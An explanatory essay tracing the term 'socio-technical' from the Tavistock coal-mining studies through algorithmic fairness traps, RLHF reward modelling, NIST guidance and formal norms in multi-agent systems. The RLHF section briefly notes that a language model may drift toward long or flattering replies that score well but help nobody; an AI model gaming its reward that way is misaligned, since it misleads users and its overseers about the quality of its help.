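# What "socio-technical" means in AI value alignment, and why its meaning is disputed

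## Where the term came from, and what value alignment is

A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that it works through, treated as one system. Hospitals and railways are examples. Researchers who study the values, fairness and safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now often call their problem or their method "socio-technical", though they disagree over what the word means. Much of their work concerns value alignment, which means making an AI system act in accordance with human values, however one specifies them. The term is much older than that research and comes from British coal mining.

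### The coal studies

The Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research body in London, opened in 1946 with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. *The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006) recounts that its founders had helped soldiers recover from the psychological damage of the war and thought their methods for working with groups could also improve jobs in industry. By 1949 the Institute had begun studying the coal industry, then Britain's chief source of power. The mines had recently been nationalised and were doing badly. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) reports that productivity had not kept pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. Eric Trist was a founding member of the Institute and led much of the work, so his history is a participant's account, written about thirty years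 later.

Later summaries differ on who commissioned the research. According to the website Eight to Late, the National Coal Board, the public body that ran the mines, asked Trist and his colleagues to help. By Trist's account, the Board had asked for a comparison of a productive mine with an unproductive one, but the term came from a different study. The researchers were unwelcome at the coal face under the Board's name. They were funded through a government productivity committee, with money that the Medical Research Council administered. They gained access through Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, who revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and returned with news of an unusual way of working in a new seam, the Haighmoor. The local managers and the union then agreed to a study.

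Bamforth's news was striking because the longwall method had changed how miners worked elsewhere. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners had regulated themselves and been responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. The longwall method put machines and a much larger group of men along one very long face. Managers gave each man a single task and left coordination to supervisors, whose methods, Trist writes, had become coercive.

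The technical sequence was demanding. Trist, Higgin and colleagues describe it in *Alternative Work Organizations* for the Durham coalfield, where the team later worked. Cuttermen undercut the coal face with electrical machines and other men cleared the cut, which left the coal ready for drilling and blasting. On the next shift, fillers shovelled the coal on to a conveyor and propped the roof. On the shift after that, pullers moved the conveyor forward while stonemen extended the tunnels. Each group worked on the face as the previous group had left it, so a badly set prop caused trouble for the men on the next shift.

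Trist and Bamforth published their article on conventional longwall working in 1951. According to Talking About Organizations' podcast page *Sociotechnical Systems*, they argued that the new method had broken up the social structure of the workers it should have benefited. Trist concluded that researchers could no longer study an organisation's social and technical sides separately. He proposed treating a workplace as a socio-technical system, where others had seen only a social one.

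The Haighmoor miners had meanwhile found a remedy by working in fairly autonomous groups that swapped roles and shifts and needed little supervision. Trist reports low absence, few accidents and high productivity. The regional board feared the shift in power that such groups would bring, stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 article. It also argued, on technical grounds, that the Haighmoor was a "shortwall" seam and that such groups would never be feasible on a longwall.

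The Durham studies tested that argument. Trist and colleagues compared two longwall panels in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of tasks. On the "conventional" panel, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own pay and single task. On the "composite" panel, 41 men formed one team, shared one pay packet equally and rotated through the tasks.

| Measure | Conventional panel | Composite panel |
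|---|---|---|
| Main tasks worked per man, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Face time spent on work outside the production cycle | 32% | 0.5% at most |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule when the filling shift ended | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks run without losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

The second row shows the mechanism. Of the conventional panel's 32 percentage points, only 7 came from unavoidable causes. The other 25 were work that one group had made for another. The second group was paid for the extra work, so nobody had a reason to stop it.

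The comparison is limited because it covers only two panels, and the composite team had organised itself, so its members may have differed from their neighbours in more than their rota. The composite face also had a thicker band of coal, 26 inches against 21, so the researchers measured each panel against its own potential. The 67% figure does not adjust for the conventional panel's poorer haulage, although Trist and colleagues attribute part of that to the work organisation too, because lagging cycles kept drawing men away from maintenance. Even after generous allowance for these differences, the comparison refutes the regional board's claim that autonomous groups could not run a longwall.

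It also makes it hard to blame the machinery alone for what had gone wrong. Allsop and Wray go further in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*. They argue that British mining groups kept their autonomy through both new technologies and changes in payment systems, and lost it only under full automation, which brought surveillance of their work. If they are right, the story that mechanisation destroyed a cohesive craft is too simple.

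### Joint optimisation

These studies led to a design rule called joint optimisation, under which the social and technical parts of a system are designed together because optimising either alone will make the whole worse. Trist contrasts this with the usual practice of the time, in which engineers chose the machinery, designed whatever organisation it seemed to require, and left management to make up for the harm to workers with better pay or kinder supervision. Trist first described the goal as finding the best "match" between the two parts. His colleague Fred Emery restated it as joint optimisation in the 1960s, in connection with a project on industrial democracy in Norway.

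Emery's reasoning starts from the difference between machines, which follow the laws of the natural sciences, and groups of people, which follow those of the human sciences and have purposes of their own. Yet neither can turn an input into an output without the other. To see the consequence, let W(s, t), which is not Trist's notation, stand for how well the whole performs with social arrangement s and technology t. Joint optimisation searches over pairs (s, t) for the highest W. Someone who first picks t by a purely technical standard, then looks for the s that suits it, will find the best pair only by luck.

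What W should measure is less clear. Trist names two outcomes, economic performance and job satisfaction, but doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. This hardly mattered in Durham, where output rose and absence fell together. The Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results, but it declined to spread the method because it did not want to disturb its dealings with the union while it closed pits. An arrangement can do better on both measures and still be rejected because someone has an interest in keeping the existing one.

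Mumford, who brought the approach into office computing, is more explicit about values. She says its practitioners always pursued two, more humane jobs and democracy at work, and she holds that the employees affected by a new system should themselves define the human needs it must meet. In the 1970s, most of her projects helped clerical staff reorganise their work around new computer systems for tasks such as invoicing and stock control. The approach had therefore reached computing decades before anyone applied the term "socio-technical" to language models.

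The founders were less definite about boundaries. Trist took the two sides to be the people and the equipment. Emery put job roles, pay and supervision on the social side, while Mumford counted the structure of the work as part of the *technical* system. Emery also wanted to apply the word "socio-technical" only to organisations that depend directly on their material means, such as mines and factories, and not to those whose main business is to instil or change values and norms. That restriction looks odd now, because the word is most common where the subject is values and norms. Trist applied the idea more broadly, to work groups, whole organisations and society at large, where he was willing to count communication media as socio-technical.

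### Two coupled systems, or one tangle

Joint optimisation presupposes that there are two things to optimise. Many scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how science and technology develop and how people live with them, reject that premise. From the 1980s, Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed actor-network theory, which holds that people and things get their abilities from the networks they belong to. Latour argued, for example, that neither a man nor his gun alone explains a shooting, because together they form a new agent with abilities and goals that neither had before. Wanda Orlikowski, who studies technology in organisations, later used the word "entanglement" for the similar view that every social practice already involves material things and every material object in use is social.

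Trist would have agreed with the entanglement view that machines and people shape each other, and he wrote of a web of mutual causality between a society's material and symbolic culture. But mutual causality requires two separate things. The Durham comparison depends on that separation, because it holds the machines fixed and varies the organisation around them. On a strict entanglement view, nobody can run such an experiment, because a conveyor that one team owns in common and a conveyor that fourteen groups quarrel over are different objects in practice, even if they are the same model.

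The Tavistock researchers could measure a mismatch and propose a remedy, but their method makes it easy to treat the technical side as neutral equipment and to look for values only among the workers. The entanglement view corrects that habit but makes it hard to say which part to change. The correction matters for AI because a language model consists largely of patterns that a computer has extracted from human writing and human judgments, so even its "technical" part is full of social material. Still, a researcher can replace the people who supplied the judgments, leave the rest of the model's design alone and see what changes. Researchers can therefore separate the social from the technical in an experiment without claiming that the two are separate in the world.

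People repeat this difference in disputes about AI, often without mentioning its history. The philosophers Olya Kudina and Ibo van de Poel list people, institutions and artefacts as components of an AI system, which puts them closer to the Tavistock view. Those who insist that the model itself is entirely social are closer to Latour.

### Value alignment and learning from human choices

Value alignment involves deciding which values a system should follow and getting the system to follow them. The second task is hard even when the first looks easy. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. That training makes it fluent but doesn't make it honest or considerate, because the text contains every sort of writing. Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, but people can judge which of two replies is better,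 and a common alignment method uses these judgments.

Suppose a user asks a model whether to move their ageing mother into a care home, and the model produces two replies. Reply A lists the costs and includes a question about what the mother wants. Reply B is that family duty comes first and the mother should stay at home. A rater, usually a paid worker with written guidelines, reads both and picks A. The question, the two replies and the rater's choice make up one item of preference data. A developer collects many thousands of these items.

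The next step turns choices into scores. A reward model is a second model, which takes a question and a reply and returns a number that stands in for human approval. To train it, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

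P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. With a = 1.2 and b = 0.2 the gap is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices which raters actually made become as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of its probability: about 0.31 here if the rater picked A, and 1.31 if the rater picked B. After enough examples the reward model can also score replies that no rater has seen.

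The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Because the reward model is only a rough guide, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts too far from the original. Without this penalty, the language model may drift towards replies that score well but help nobody, such as long or flattering ones. A variant called direct preference optimisation applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself, so it needs no separate reward model. Some developers also have another AI system make the comparisons, using written principles.

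The basic model behind the formula has one scale of quality for everybody and treats disagreement as noise around it. Suppose 100 raters compare the two replies about the mother, and 75 choose A. The gap in scores that best fits those choices is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, whether the 25 dissenters have nothing in common or all come from communities where caring for one's parents at home is a plain obligation. The score therefore represents the approval of particular raters following particular guidelines, but it doesn't show who those raters were or what the guidelines required.

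In RLHF, a company hires raters, writes their instructions and chooses the questions, then uses the ratings to adjust a model. After release, people use the same model in other settings. The reply that includes a question about what the mother wants may serve a family well at home. In a hospital office under pressure to clear beds, staff may paste the same reply into a form without ever asking her. The reward model would give the reply the same score in both places, because its only inputs are the question and the reply.

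There are good reasons to concentrate on the model. A developer controls it, can test it before release and can correct it once for millions of users, while nobody controls all the hospitals and households that will use it. But in the Durham pits, absence was 20% under one way of organising the work and 8% under another, with the same cutting technology, and inspecting the machines would not have revealed the difference. The question is whether the thing to be aligned is the model alone or the model together with its surroundings.

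## Fairness research: counting people and institutions as part of the system

Researchers on algorithmic fairness had to decide what counts as the system well before chatbots became common. They study programs that help officials and companies decide who gets a job, a loan or release from jail, and they try to stop these programs from harming some groups more than others. Most of the programs use machine learning, which means they find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. Researchers usually defined fairness as a formula about a program's inputs and outputs, then adjusted the program until it satisfied the formula.

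Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued against this approach in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They hold that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as hiring or criminal justice, and that a program is only one part of such a system. The criticism came from inside the field, since two of the five authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had published fairness formulas themselves. Fairness research took "socio-technical" to mean that fairness belongs to the algorithm together with its users, their institutions and the setting, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the algorithm alone.

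### The framing trap, with numbers

Computer scientists learn early to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else. Selbst and colleagues describe three ways to draw the box's boundary. In the *algorithmic frame*, a researcher takes the data as given and asks only how well the program predicts. The *data frame* includes the data, so the researcher can also ask whether the data are unfair to some group or whether errors affect one race more than others. Most fairness research uses this frame. The *socio-technical frame* also includes the people and institutions that act on the output.

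Researchers fall into the framing trap when they leave out part of the system that is supposed to be fair. The main example is the risk score that many American courts use at arraignment, the hearing at which a judge releases a defendant, sets bail or orders detention until trial. A program estimates the chance that the defendant will miss later hearings, and the judge receives the result as a recommendation. The developer may promise that dividing the scores into low, medium and high risk at certain thresholds will keep racial disparity below some percentage. But some judges defer to the score, some ignore it and some depart from it in biased ways.

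An invented example shows how this affects the promise. Two groups each have 100 defendants, of whom 60 would attend their hearings if released and 40 would not. The tool makes the same errors in both groups. The judge accepts every recommendation to release. She also accepts every recommendation to detain in group B, but only half of them in group A, and her overrides are unrelated to who would actually attend.

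| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would attend | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, the tool recommends detaining | 12 (20%) | 12 (20%) |
| Of these, the judge detains | 6 (10%) | 12 (20%) |
| Would not attend | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, the tool recommends releasing | 12 (30%) | 12 (30%) |
| Of these, the judge releases | 26 (65%) | 12 (30%) |
| Total in jail before trial | 20 | 40 |

An audit of the tool would find no difference between the groups. Yet a member of group B who would have attended is twice as likely to wait for trial in jail.

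The general relation is simple. Let q be the share of would-be attenders whom the tool recommends detaining, f the share of those recommendations that the judge follows, and r the share of would-be attenders she detains although the tool recommends release. The share who end up in jail needlessly is then

f × q + r × (1 − q)

In group A this is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Now suppose the judge also detains one in six of the group B defendants whom the tool would release. Needless detentions in group B rise from 12 to 20 out of 60, and this increase of eight is larger than the earlier gap of six between the groups. Overriding even a small share of release recommendations has this much effect because the tool recommends release for most defendants who would attend court, so the judge has far more chances to override a release than a detention.

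A judge who departs from the tool's recommendations does not necessarily make outcomes unfair. If she ignored a random half of the detention recommendations in both groups, needless detention would be 10% in each. But if she detained only defendants with very high scores, the rates might differ even though she treated both groups alike, because the developer had checked that they were equal only at the original threshold. A judge could also correct for a tool's bias. If a tool wrongly recommends detention for 40% of group B and 20% of group A, and she follows half of its recommendations for B and all of them for A, needless detention is 20% in each group.

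As a remedy, Selbst and colleagues propose that designers should plan for what people will do as well as what the machinery will do. They take this idea from John Law, a founder of actor-network theory, who called it "heterogeneous engineering". For a court, designers should study how judges use the scores, and any promise of fairness should cover the decision to detain or release. Researchers who compare a language model's opinions with those of a social group leave a similar gap between the model's output and what happens to people.

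### The other four traps

A tool that models the judge is built for one court, and installing it in another can cause trouble, even within the same country. Selbst and colleagues call this the portability trap. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and machine learning encourages reuse because predicting who will reoffend, default on a loan or turn out to be a bad employee is formally the same task. As a warning, Selbst and colleagues cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had assumed different electrical fittings and had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for the power. Akrich called such built-in expectations about use a "script". Selbst and colleagues want developers to write down the script and its limits, and they want anyone who adopts a ready-made tool to check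 it against local conditions, even if it is labelled "fair".

The formalism trap is mistaking a formula for the whole of a social concept. Under a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a hiring test looks suspect if one group's pass rate is below 80% of another's. If 50 of 100 men pass and only 35 of 100 women do, the ratio is 70%. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had helped turn this guideline into a mathematical measure of "disparate impact". The measure includes the 80% threshold but leaves out the legal argument that follows. The employer may answer that the test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the worker may reply that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less.

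Formulas can also conflict. Journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, had different error rates for different races. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for each. Both standards sound reasonable, but when groups differ in how often the predicted event happens, a tool generally cannot satisfy both. In the example above, the tool recommends detaining 40 people in each group, of whom 28, or 70%, would have missed a hearing. Suppose that in a third group, only 20 people in 100 would miss one. With unchanged error rates, the tool recommends detaining 14 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80, so only 47% of the people it recommends detaining would have missed a hearing. Mathematics can reveal this conflict but can't settle it, because the choice depends on the consequences of an error. An employer who wrongly passes a weak applicant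 wastes an interview, while a court that wrongly marks a defendant as dangerous may jail an innocent person.

Selbst and colleagues leave designers free to use formulas but ask them to consider whose problem a definition of fairness solves, to listen to people who seldom have a say in choosing it, and to leave room for challenge. A court, for example, could use a model simple enough to explain and hold a formal procedure in which the defence lawyer can contest its score.

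The ripple effect trap is the failure to consider how a new tool may change the habits of the judges who use it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company made it, and they may behave differently once they have seen hundreds of scores. The sociologist Steve Barley found that when CT scanners arrived in two otherwise identical hospitals, radiologists and technicians used them as weapons in an existing struggle. A score can also change what a court values. At sentencing it measures how dangerous someone is, which bears on only one of at least seven traditional reasons for punishment, but the court may give that reason more weight because it comes with a number. The recommended precautions are pilot studies and "what if" scenarios. In one such scenario, a town adopts a tool to reduce its jail population and then elects a government that uses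 the same tool to keep people in jail.

The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must involve technology. If the aim is to reduce detention before trial, a court could release everyone accused of a non-violent crime without using a risk score. Selbst and colleagues therefore advise designers to work through the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything and leaving the framing of the model until last. Sometimes the law already requires a risk tool, as Pennsylvania's does at sentencing.

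These cases are good evidence that each mistake can happen, but they don't show how often it does or how much unfairness in courts and workplaces it causes.

### The argument, and the problem of where to stop

The case against judging an algorithm alone runs as follows:

1. Fairness concerns what happens to people and how it comes about.
2. A program's output does not settle what happens. People and institutions turn it into a decision.
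3. They may do this differently for different groups, in different places and at different times.
4. The same program can therefore be part of a fair system or an unfair one.
5. So inspecting the program alone cannot establish that its use is fair.

The second premise is the easiest to challenge. It clearly holds for a score that a judge may ignore, but less clearly for software that rejects job applicants before anyone reads their letters. The software's output is almost the same as the outcome, so an audit of the program shows much more than it would in the judge's case. Even so, the auditor needs to know which jobs are at stake and whether rejected applicants can appeal.

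Selbst and colleagues also make the stronger claim that it is a category error to apply the word "fair" to a technology apart from its social context. The five steps do not prove that. If a tool wrongly recommends detention twice as often for one group, that group has a reason to complain before any judge has used it, because somebody will have to undo the disadvantage. It seems better to say that an audit of the program provides evidence about fairness but can't settle the question.

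One objection is that every analysis has to draw a boundary somewhere. The judge sees only the defendants whom police chose to arrest and prosecutors chose to charge, and some of them will miss a hearing because they are poor. If leaving out the judge is a mistake, leaving out the police seems to be one too, but a researcher who tries to include everything will never finish.

Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can design for every social contingency, and that an analysis covering the whole world would be useless. But they argue that researchers should include at least one social element alongside the technical one, and should state which parts of the system they examined so that others know how far a guarantee of fairness extends. The minimum of one social element is too easy to meet, since a crude model of a single judge would satisfy it. Disclosure is more useful because it shows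 readers what was left out. The worked example suggests a further test, which is to include an element if a plausible change in its behaviour would reverse the conclusion. The judge easily meets this test, but applying it requires some knowledge of how judges behave, which the code doesn't contain.

Selbst and colleagues draw on Law and Latour, who refuse to separate people from things, but their advice is closer to the Tavistock approach. A researcher who varies the judge while holding the score fixed is using the Durham team's method, which held the coal-cutting machinery fixed.

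### Why adding a human is not enough

Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) reach similar conclusions in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*. Their field is information systems, the study of how organisations use computing, where joint optimisation remained a guiding idea. They reviewed about 300 articles (310 according to the abstract, though the two searches they describe add up to 280) and looked for assumptions the writers took for granted. They do not claim that every article makes every assumption.

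Much of Dolata and colleagues' list of assumptions in technical research matches the traps. Researchers assume that a formula can fully capture fairness, that a method that worked on one set of data will work elsewhere, and that a fair component will stay fair once engineers connect it to others. Dolata and colleagues add that technical work tends to treat all unfairness as a matter of distribution. For example, when a face recognition system does not work for some people of colour, the failure is an affront to their dignity, but researchers often recast it as an uneven distribution of errors.

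Unlike Selbst and colleagues, they are almost as hard on the social critics, who they say lump all technical methods together, look for a single culprit in either the software or its makers, and sometimes idealise the human decisions that came before. When each side neglects the other, measures that make sense by themselves can conflict in practice. For example, a legislature may try to prevent discrimination by forbidding organisations to collect data on race, but most fairness methods need that data to detect discrimination and cannot work under the ban.

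They also reject a popular remedy, the "human in the loop", in which an employee must approve each decision that the software proposes. The remedy depends on the employee being independent and critical. In practice, the software influences what employees pay attention to and may determine the form of their answer, and they tend to justify its output instead of checking it. Dolata and colleagues would assess the person and the program together. The pre-trial example also supports this approach, though there the human introduced the disparity herself rather than rubber-stamping the tool's output.

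However, they go too far in saying that nobody can predict a fairer system from a fairer technical component. In the formula above, reducing q reduces needless detention whenever f is greater than r, meaning the judge is more likely to detain a would-be attender when the tool recommends detention. A better tool therefore helps if her habits stay the same. The prediction fails if her habits change in response, which could happen, but a pilot study can check for this.

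Dolata and colleagues also set a demanding standard of success. They want the whole system to reach "coherence", in which it produces fewer biases, and they say that an audit would have to cover all possible biases. A court whose judge, software and prosecutor agree perfectly is coherent, but it can still be harsh, so coherence cannot substitute for fairness. Nobody can list all possible biases either. The boundary objection is therefore harder for Dolata and colleagues to answer than for Selbst and colleagues, who ask researchers only to state where they drew the boundary.

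### The word in official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the word in its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature", meaning that societal dynamics and human behaviour influence them. Risks can arise from how people use a system, who operates it, the other AI systems it interacts with and the social setting.

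This meaning is looser than the one in fairness research. NIST defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Under that definition the judge influences the system, whereas Selbst and colleagues count her as part of it. NIST comes closer to their view elsewhere in the guide, where it lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, which include reliability, security and privacy as well as fairness. It calls all of them "socio-technical system attributes" that depend on the behaviour of organisations and of the people who oversee the technology. An organisation that took this seriously would have to look at its own staff and procedures even when testing for security, which many engineers would regard as purely technical.

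The guide sorts the work into four functions: governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Because the guide is voluntary, an organisation can use its vocabulary without changing much. Its content can also be revised for political reasons. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and a new version is in preparation. "Socio-technical" is not on that list, but the revision could change which social effects organisations look for when they follow the guide. This is a fair example of why Selbst and colleagues warned against giving a contested idea a fixed definition in code.

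### What AI researchers mean by "bias"

If the socio-technical view had spread through AI research, it should show in how researchers write about bias. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) examined 6,520 articles, slightly more than half from journals and the rest from conferences. They used topic modelling, in which a program finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same texts and people then work out what each set is about. The program produced 39 topics, and the team kept the 24 that reappeared in repeated runs, then dropped six of those as incoherent or irrelevant.

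The meaning of "bias" varies widely across the remaining 18 topics. In some, it means discrimination by race or gender. In work on neural networks, it is an adjustable number inside the model, set during training. In medical imaging, the "bias field" is a smooth distortion that spoils MRI scans. Some researchers add bias on purpose. For example, people tend to look at the centre of a picture, so a program that predicts where they will look does better if it also favours the centre.

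Jarrahi and colleagues group the topics into four themes and find two broad conceptions of bias across them. In the technical conception, bias is a persistent departure from accuracy that better statistics can reduce. In the socio-technical conception, it is a departure from fair outcomes for social groups, and arises from how algorithms and institutions interact. They conclude that the field has no shared understanding of bias and urge researchers to say what they mean by it.

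That advice is sensible, but the study overstates the disagreement. The team searched for the word "bias", so its results were bound to include unrelated uses. An engineer who adjusts a bias parameter does not disagree with a sociologist who studies discrimination, because they mean different things by the word. The study also relies on titles, keywords and abstracts in English, where researchers have little room to explain what they mean by bias.

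The line between the two conceptions is also uncertain, and Jarrahi and colleagues admit that many topics mix them. They place the "data bias" theme nearer the socio-technical side, yet it includes work on search algorithms by researchers who, by their own description, often take no interest in what the algorithms will be used for. That side also includes a project to build a collection of face images balanced by race. The project's purpose is social, but Selbst and colleagues would place it in the data frame, because the analysis leaves out the people who will use the resulting software and the institutions that will act on its output.

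## Value alignment of whole systems: design, norms and democratic choice

Fairness researchers shifted their attention from the program to the court or office that uses it, and some researchers on value alignment have done the same in three ways. Systems engineers trace how decisions pass between software and people. Multi-agent researchers, who study interactions among many people and programs, formally specify who owes what to whom. Others treat alignment as a political choice and want the people a system affects to debate what "safe" or "fair" should mean before anyone measures it.

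### The parts of an AI system

Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, take the example of a government agency that uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. How fairly the agency treats claimants depends partly on the algorithm, but also on whether staff may depart from its advice, whether the agency prioritizes catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether claimants can appeal to someone independent.

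They take three kinds of part from earlier philosophy of technology: technologies, human agents and institutions. By institutions they mean rules, including laws and habits, not organisations. Van de Poel had proposed two further parts for AI: artificial agents, which are programs that adapt to their surroundings on their own, and technical rules, which govern how such programs interact. The list is useful because it shows how many things an agency could change. For example, a better appeals procedure might protect claimants even if the algorithm stayed the same.

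Kudina and van de Poel also think that values both guide people in difficult situations and grow out of what people do with technology, and can change with it. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, object to the common claim that developers "embed" values in AI. They argue that if AI means a computational artefact, a value is the wrong kind of thing to put into it. If AI means a socio-technical system, values are already part of it, so nobody adds them from outside.

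This dispute is partly about words. A developer who makes the fraud algorithm very sensitive knows that more innocent claimants will be suspected, and it is natural to call that choice "embedding a value". But the code doesn't show how much the choice matters, because one agency may send suspects a polite letter while another stops their payments the same day.

### How good parts can make a bad system

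Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, argue that even ethically perfect software does not guarantee an ethically perfect system. They worked at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, and drew mainly on fairness audits. They analyse the "decision pipeline", a chain of decisions by people or programs in which earlier decisions affect later ones. In American criminal justice, the chain runs from policing through pre-trial detention and sentencing to treatment in prison and parole, and officials use risk scores at several of these points.

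A system can fail a fairness guideline even when each of its parts meets it. In a hypothetical hiring process, an employer uses a CV screen, a written test and an interview, and women pass each stage at 85% of the men's rate. Each stage meets the 80% guideline for hiring tests, but women's chance of passing all three is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 61%, of the men's.

Osoba and colleagues describe two other mechanisms. They call one an "impedance mismatch", by analogy with the signal lost between poorly matched circuits. Here the loss occurs when a decision passes between software and a person. Their example is a tool that flagged high-risk cases for child welfare workers. It was more accurate than existing practice, but caseworkers overrode it more often than seemed justified, and its developers had not yet worked out why.

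Suppose, for illustration, that caseworkers judge 70 of 100 cases correctly on their own and the tool judges 80 correctly. The caseworkers then reverse 25 of the tool's 100 recommendations. If they choose those 25 without regard to whether the tool is right, they overturn 20 correct recommendations and fix 5 wrong ones. The total falls to 65 correct decisions, fewer than before the agency bought the tool. If 15 of the 25 reversals fix errors, the total rises to 85, more than the tool achieves alone. Osoba and colleagues therefore say that discretion is not good or bad in itself.

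The other mechanism is a feedback loop in predictive policing, which earlier researchers had found in simulations. In a minimal version, two districts each have one crime a day, which is recorded only if a patrol is there. District A starts with 11 recorded crimes and district B with 10. The software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, so after 30 days A has 41 recorded crimes and B still has 10. The software looks accurate because the patrol finds a crime in A every day, but B has just as much crime and none of it is recorded. The police could correct this by changing how they gather the data, for instance by sending some patrols at random.

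One could fairly object that this software was never aligned, because it treated police records as a measure of crime. The argument depends on what "aligned" means for a component. If an aligned component is one that does the right thing in its actual setting, engineers have to study that setting before they can call it aligned. If it is one that passes tests in isolation, aligned components can add up to a misaligned system.

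Looking at the whole pipeline also widens the choice of remedies. An agency can build oversight and compensation around an imperfect tool instead of waiting for a perfect one. Osoba and colleagues suggest modelling a regulator as a learner that observes outcomes and adjusts the penalties and rewards it gives to firms. But they admit that researchers who draw these maps, including themselves, often end up using them to choose single algorithms to audit. They also deliberately take no position on which values a system should serve, so someone else must decide what the regulator should aim for.

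### Norms as formal objects

Multi-agent researchers try to make explicit who may complain about decisions, which a map of where decisions go in a pipeline doesn't show. Singh, in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, developed his approach for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project in which laboratories, universities, teachers and members of the public share underwater vehicles, buoys and data. No participant has authority over the others. People in such arrangements usually settle terms by telephone, which would not work for thousands of participants.

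Singh formalises a socio-technical system as an organisation with two or more roles, and defines each role by the norms that apply to it. The people and organisations that hold the roles are *principals*, and the programs that act for them are *agents*. A norm is an expectation that one principal may hold another to. Singh, in *Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, gives every norm the same form:

Norm(subject, object, context, antecedent, consequent)

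The subject is the party the norm binds, and the object is the party entitled to hold the subject to it. The context is the organisation in which the norm applies. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is what the subject must, may or must not do. Singh (2025), in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, renames the subject the "expectee" and the object the "expecter", and lists four types of norm: commitments, authorisations, prohibitions and powers. A power lets one party change what others owe each other.

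In one of Singh's cases, a researcher borrows an instrument and must not change its firmware, the software built into it. Written out, the norm is:

Prohibition(borrower, owner, Ocean Observatories Initiative, the instrument is on loan to the borrower, the borrower changes the firmware)

The borrower violates a prohibition if its antecedent and consequent are both true, but violates a commitment if the antecedent is true and the consequent is false. For example, a borrower who has promised to put the instrument in power-saving mode after an experiment breaks that commitment if he doesn't do so when the experiment ends.

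The formula does not physically stop him, since he has the instrument. But if the owner finds out, she can complain to the Initiative, which may make him replace the instrument or may cancel his account. Singh expects some violations and thinks some deserve forgiveness. In another of his cases, a severe algae bloom develops below the surface of a bay, and a researcher tells the press without the permission the agreement requires. The Initiative excuses the researcher because the disclosure protected public health.

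That case also shows a gap: people who merely live around the bay have no role in the organisation, so its norms need not include any duties to them. Their safety counts only because the Initiative chooses to consider it.

Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, extend the approach to ethics. They judge a system by its stakeholders' values, the norms on its agents, the outcomes and the arrangements for accountability. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, applies similar ideas to a photo-sharing app, where software acting for a user called Alice may post a picture of her with her friends. The rule that protects each friend could read:

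Prohibition(Alice, friend, photo app, the friend is in the picture and has not consented, Alice posts the picture)

Singh contrasts such "microsocieties" with courts and banks, whose rules software developers cannot easily change. His meaning of "socio-technical" is therefore narrower and more exact than the one used in fairness research. A program can check whether someone broke a rule, but only because somebody has already decided who the parties are and what they owe one another.

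### Estimating what people value

Members of an organisation may follow its norms and still dislike them. Multi-agent researchers use *value inference* to find out whether the norms suit the members. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides this process into three steps. *Identification* is finding the values that matter in a given setting, *estimation* is working out how each person ranks them, and *aggregation* is combining the individual rankings into one for the society.

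Their example is an online consultation on COVID-19 rules, in which participants discuss and vote on proposals while software agents moderate. Liscio and colleagues want the estimates to draw on people's reasons as well as their choices, because choices alone are ambiguous. Suppose a participant called Amber votes against a mask rule. A program that used only her vote might infer that she puts freedom above safety. But she may have explained that her deaf mother cannot lip-read when people wear masks. If the list of values does not include inclusion, more voting data will not correct the estimate of Amber's values. In the proposed system, Amber's agent would detect that her estimated values differ from the society's and ask her why. Her answer might lead the organisers to change the list, the estimate or the method of aggregation.

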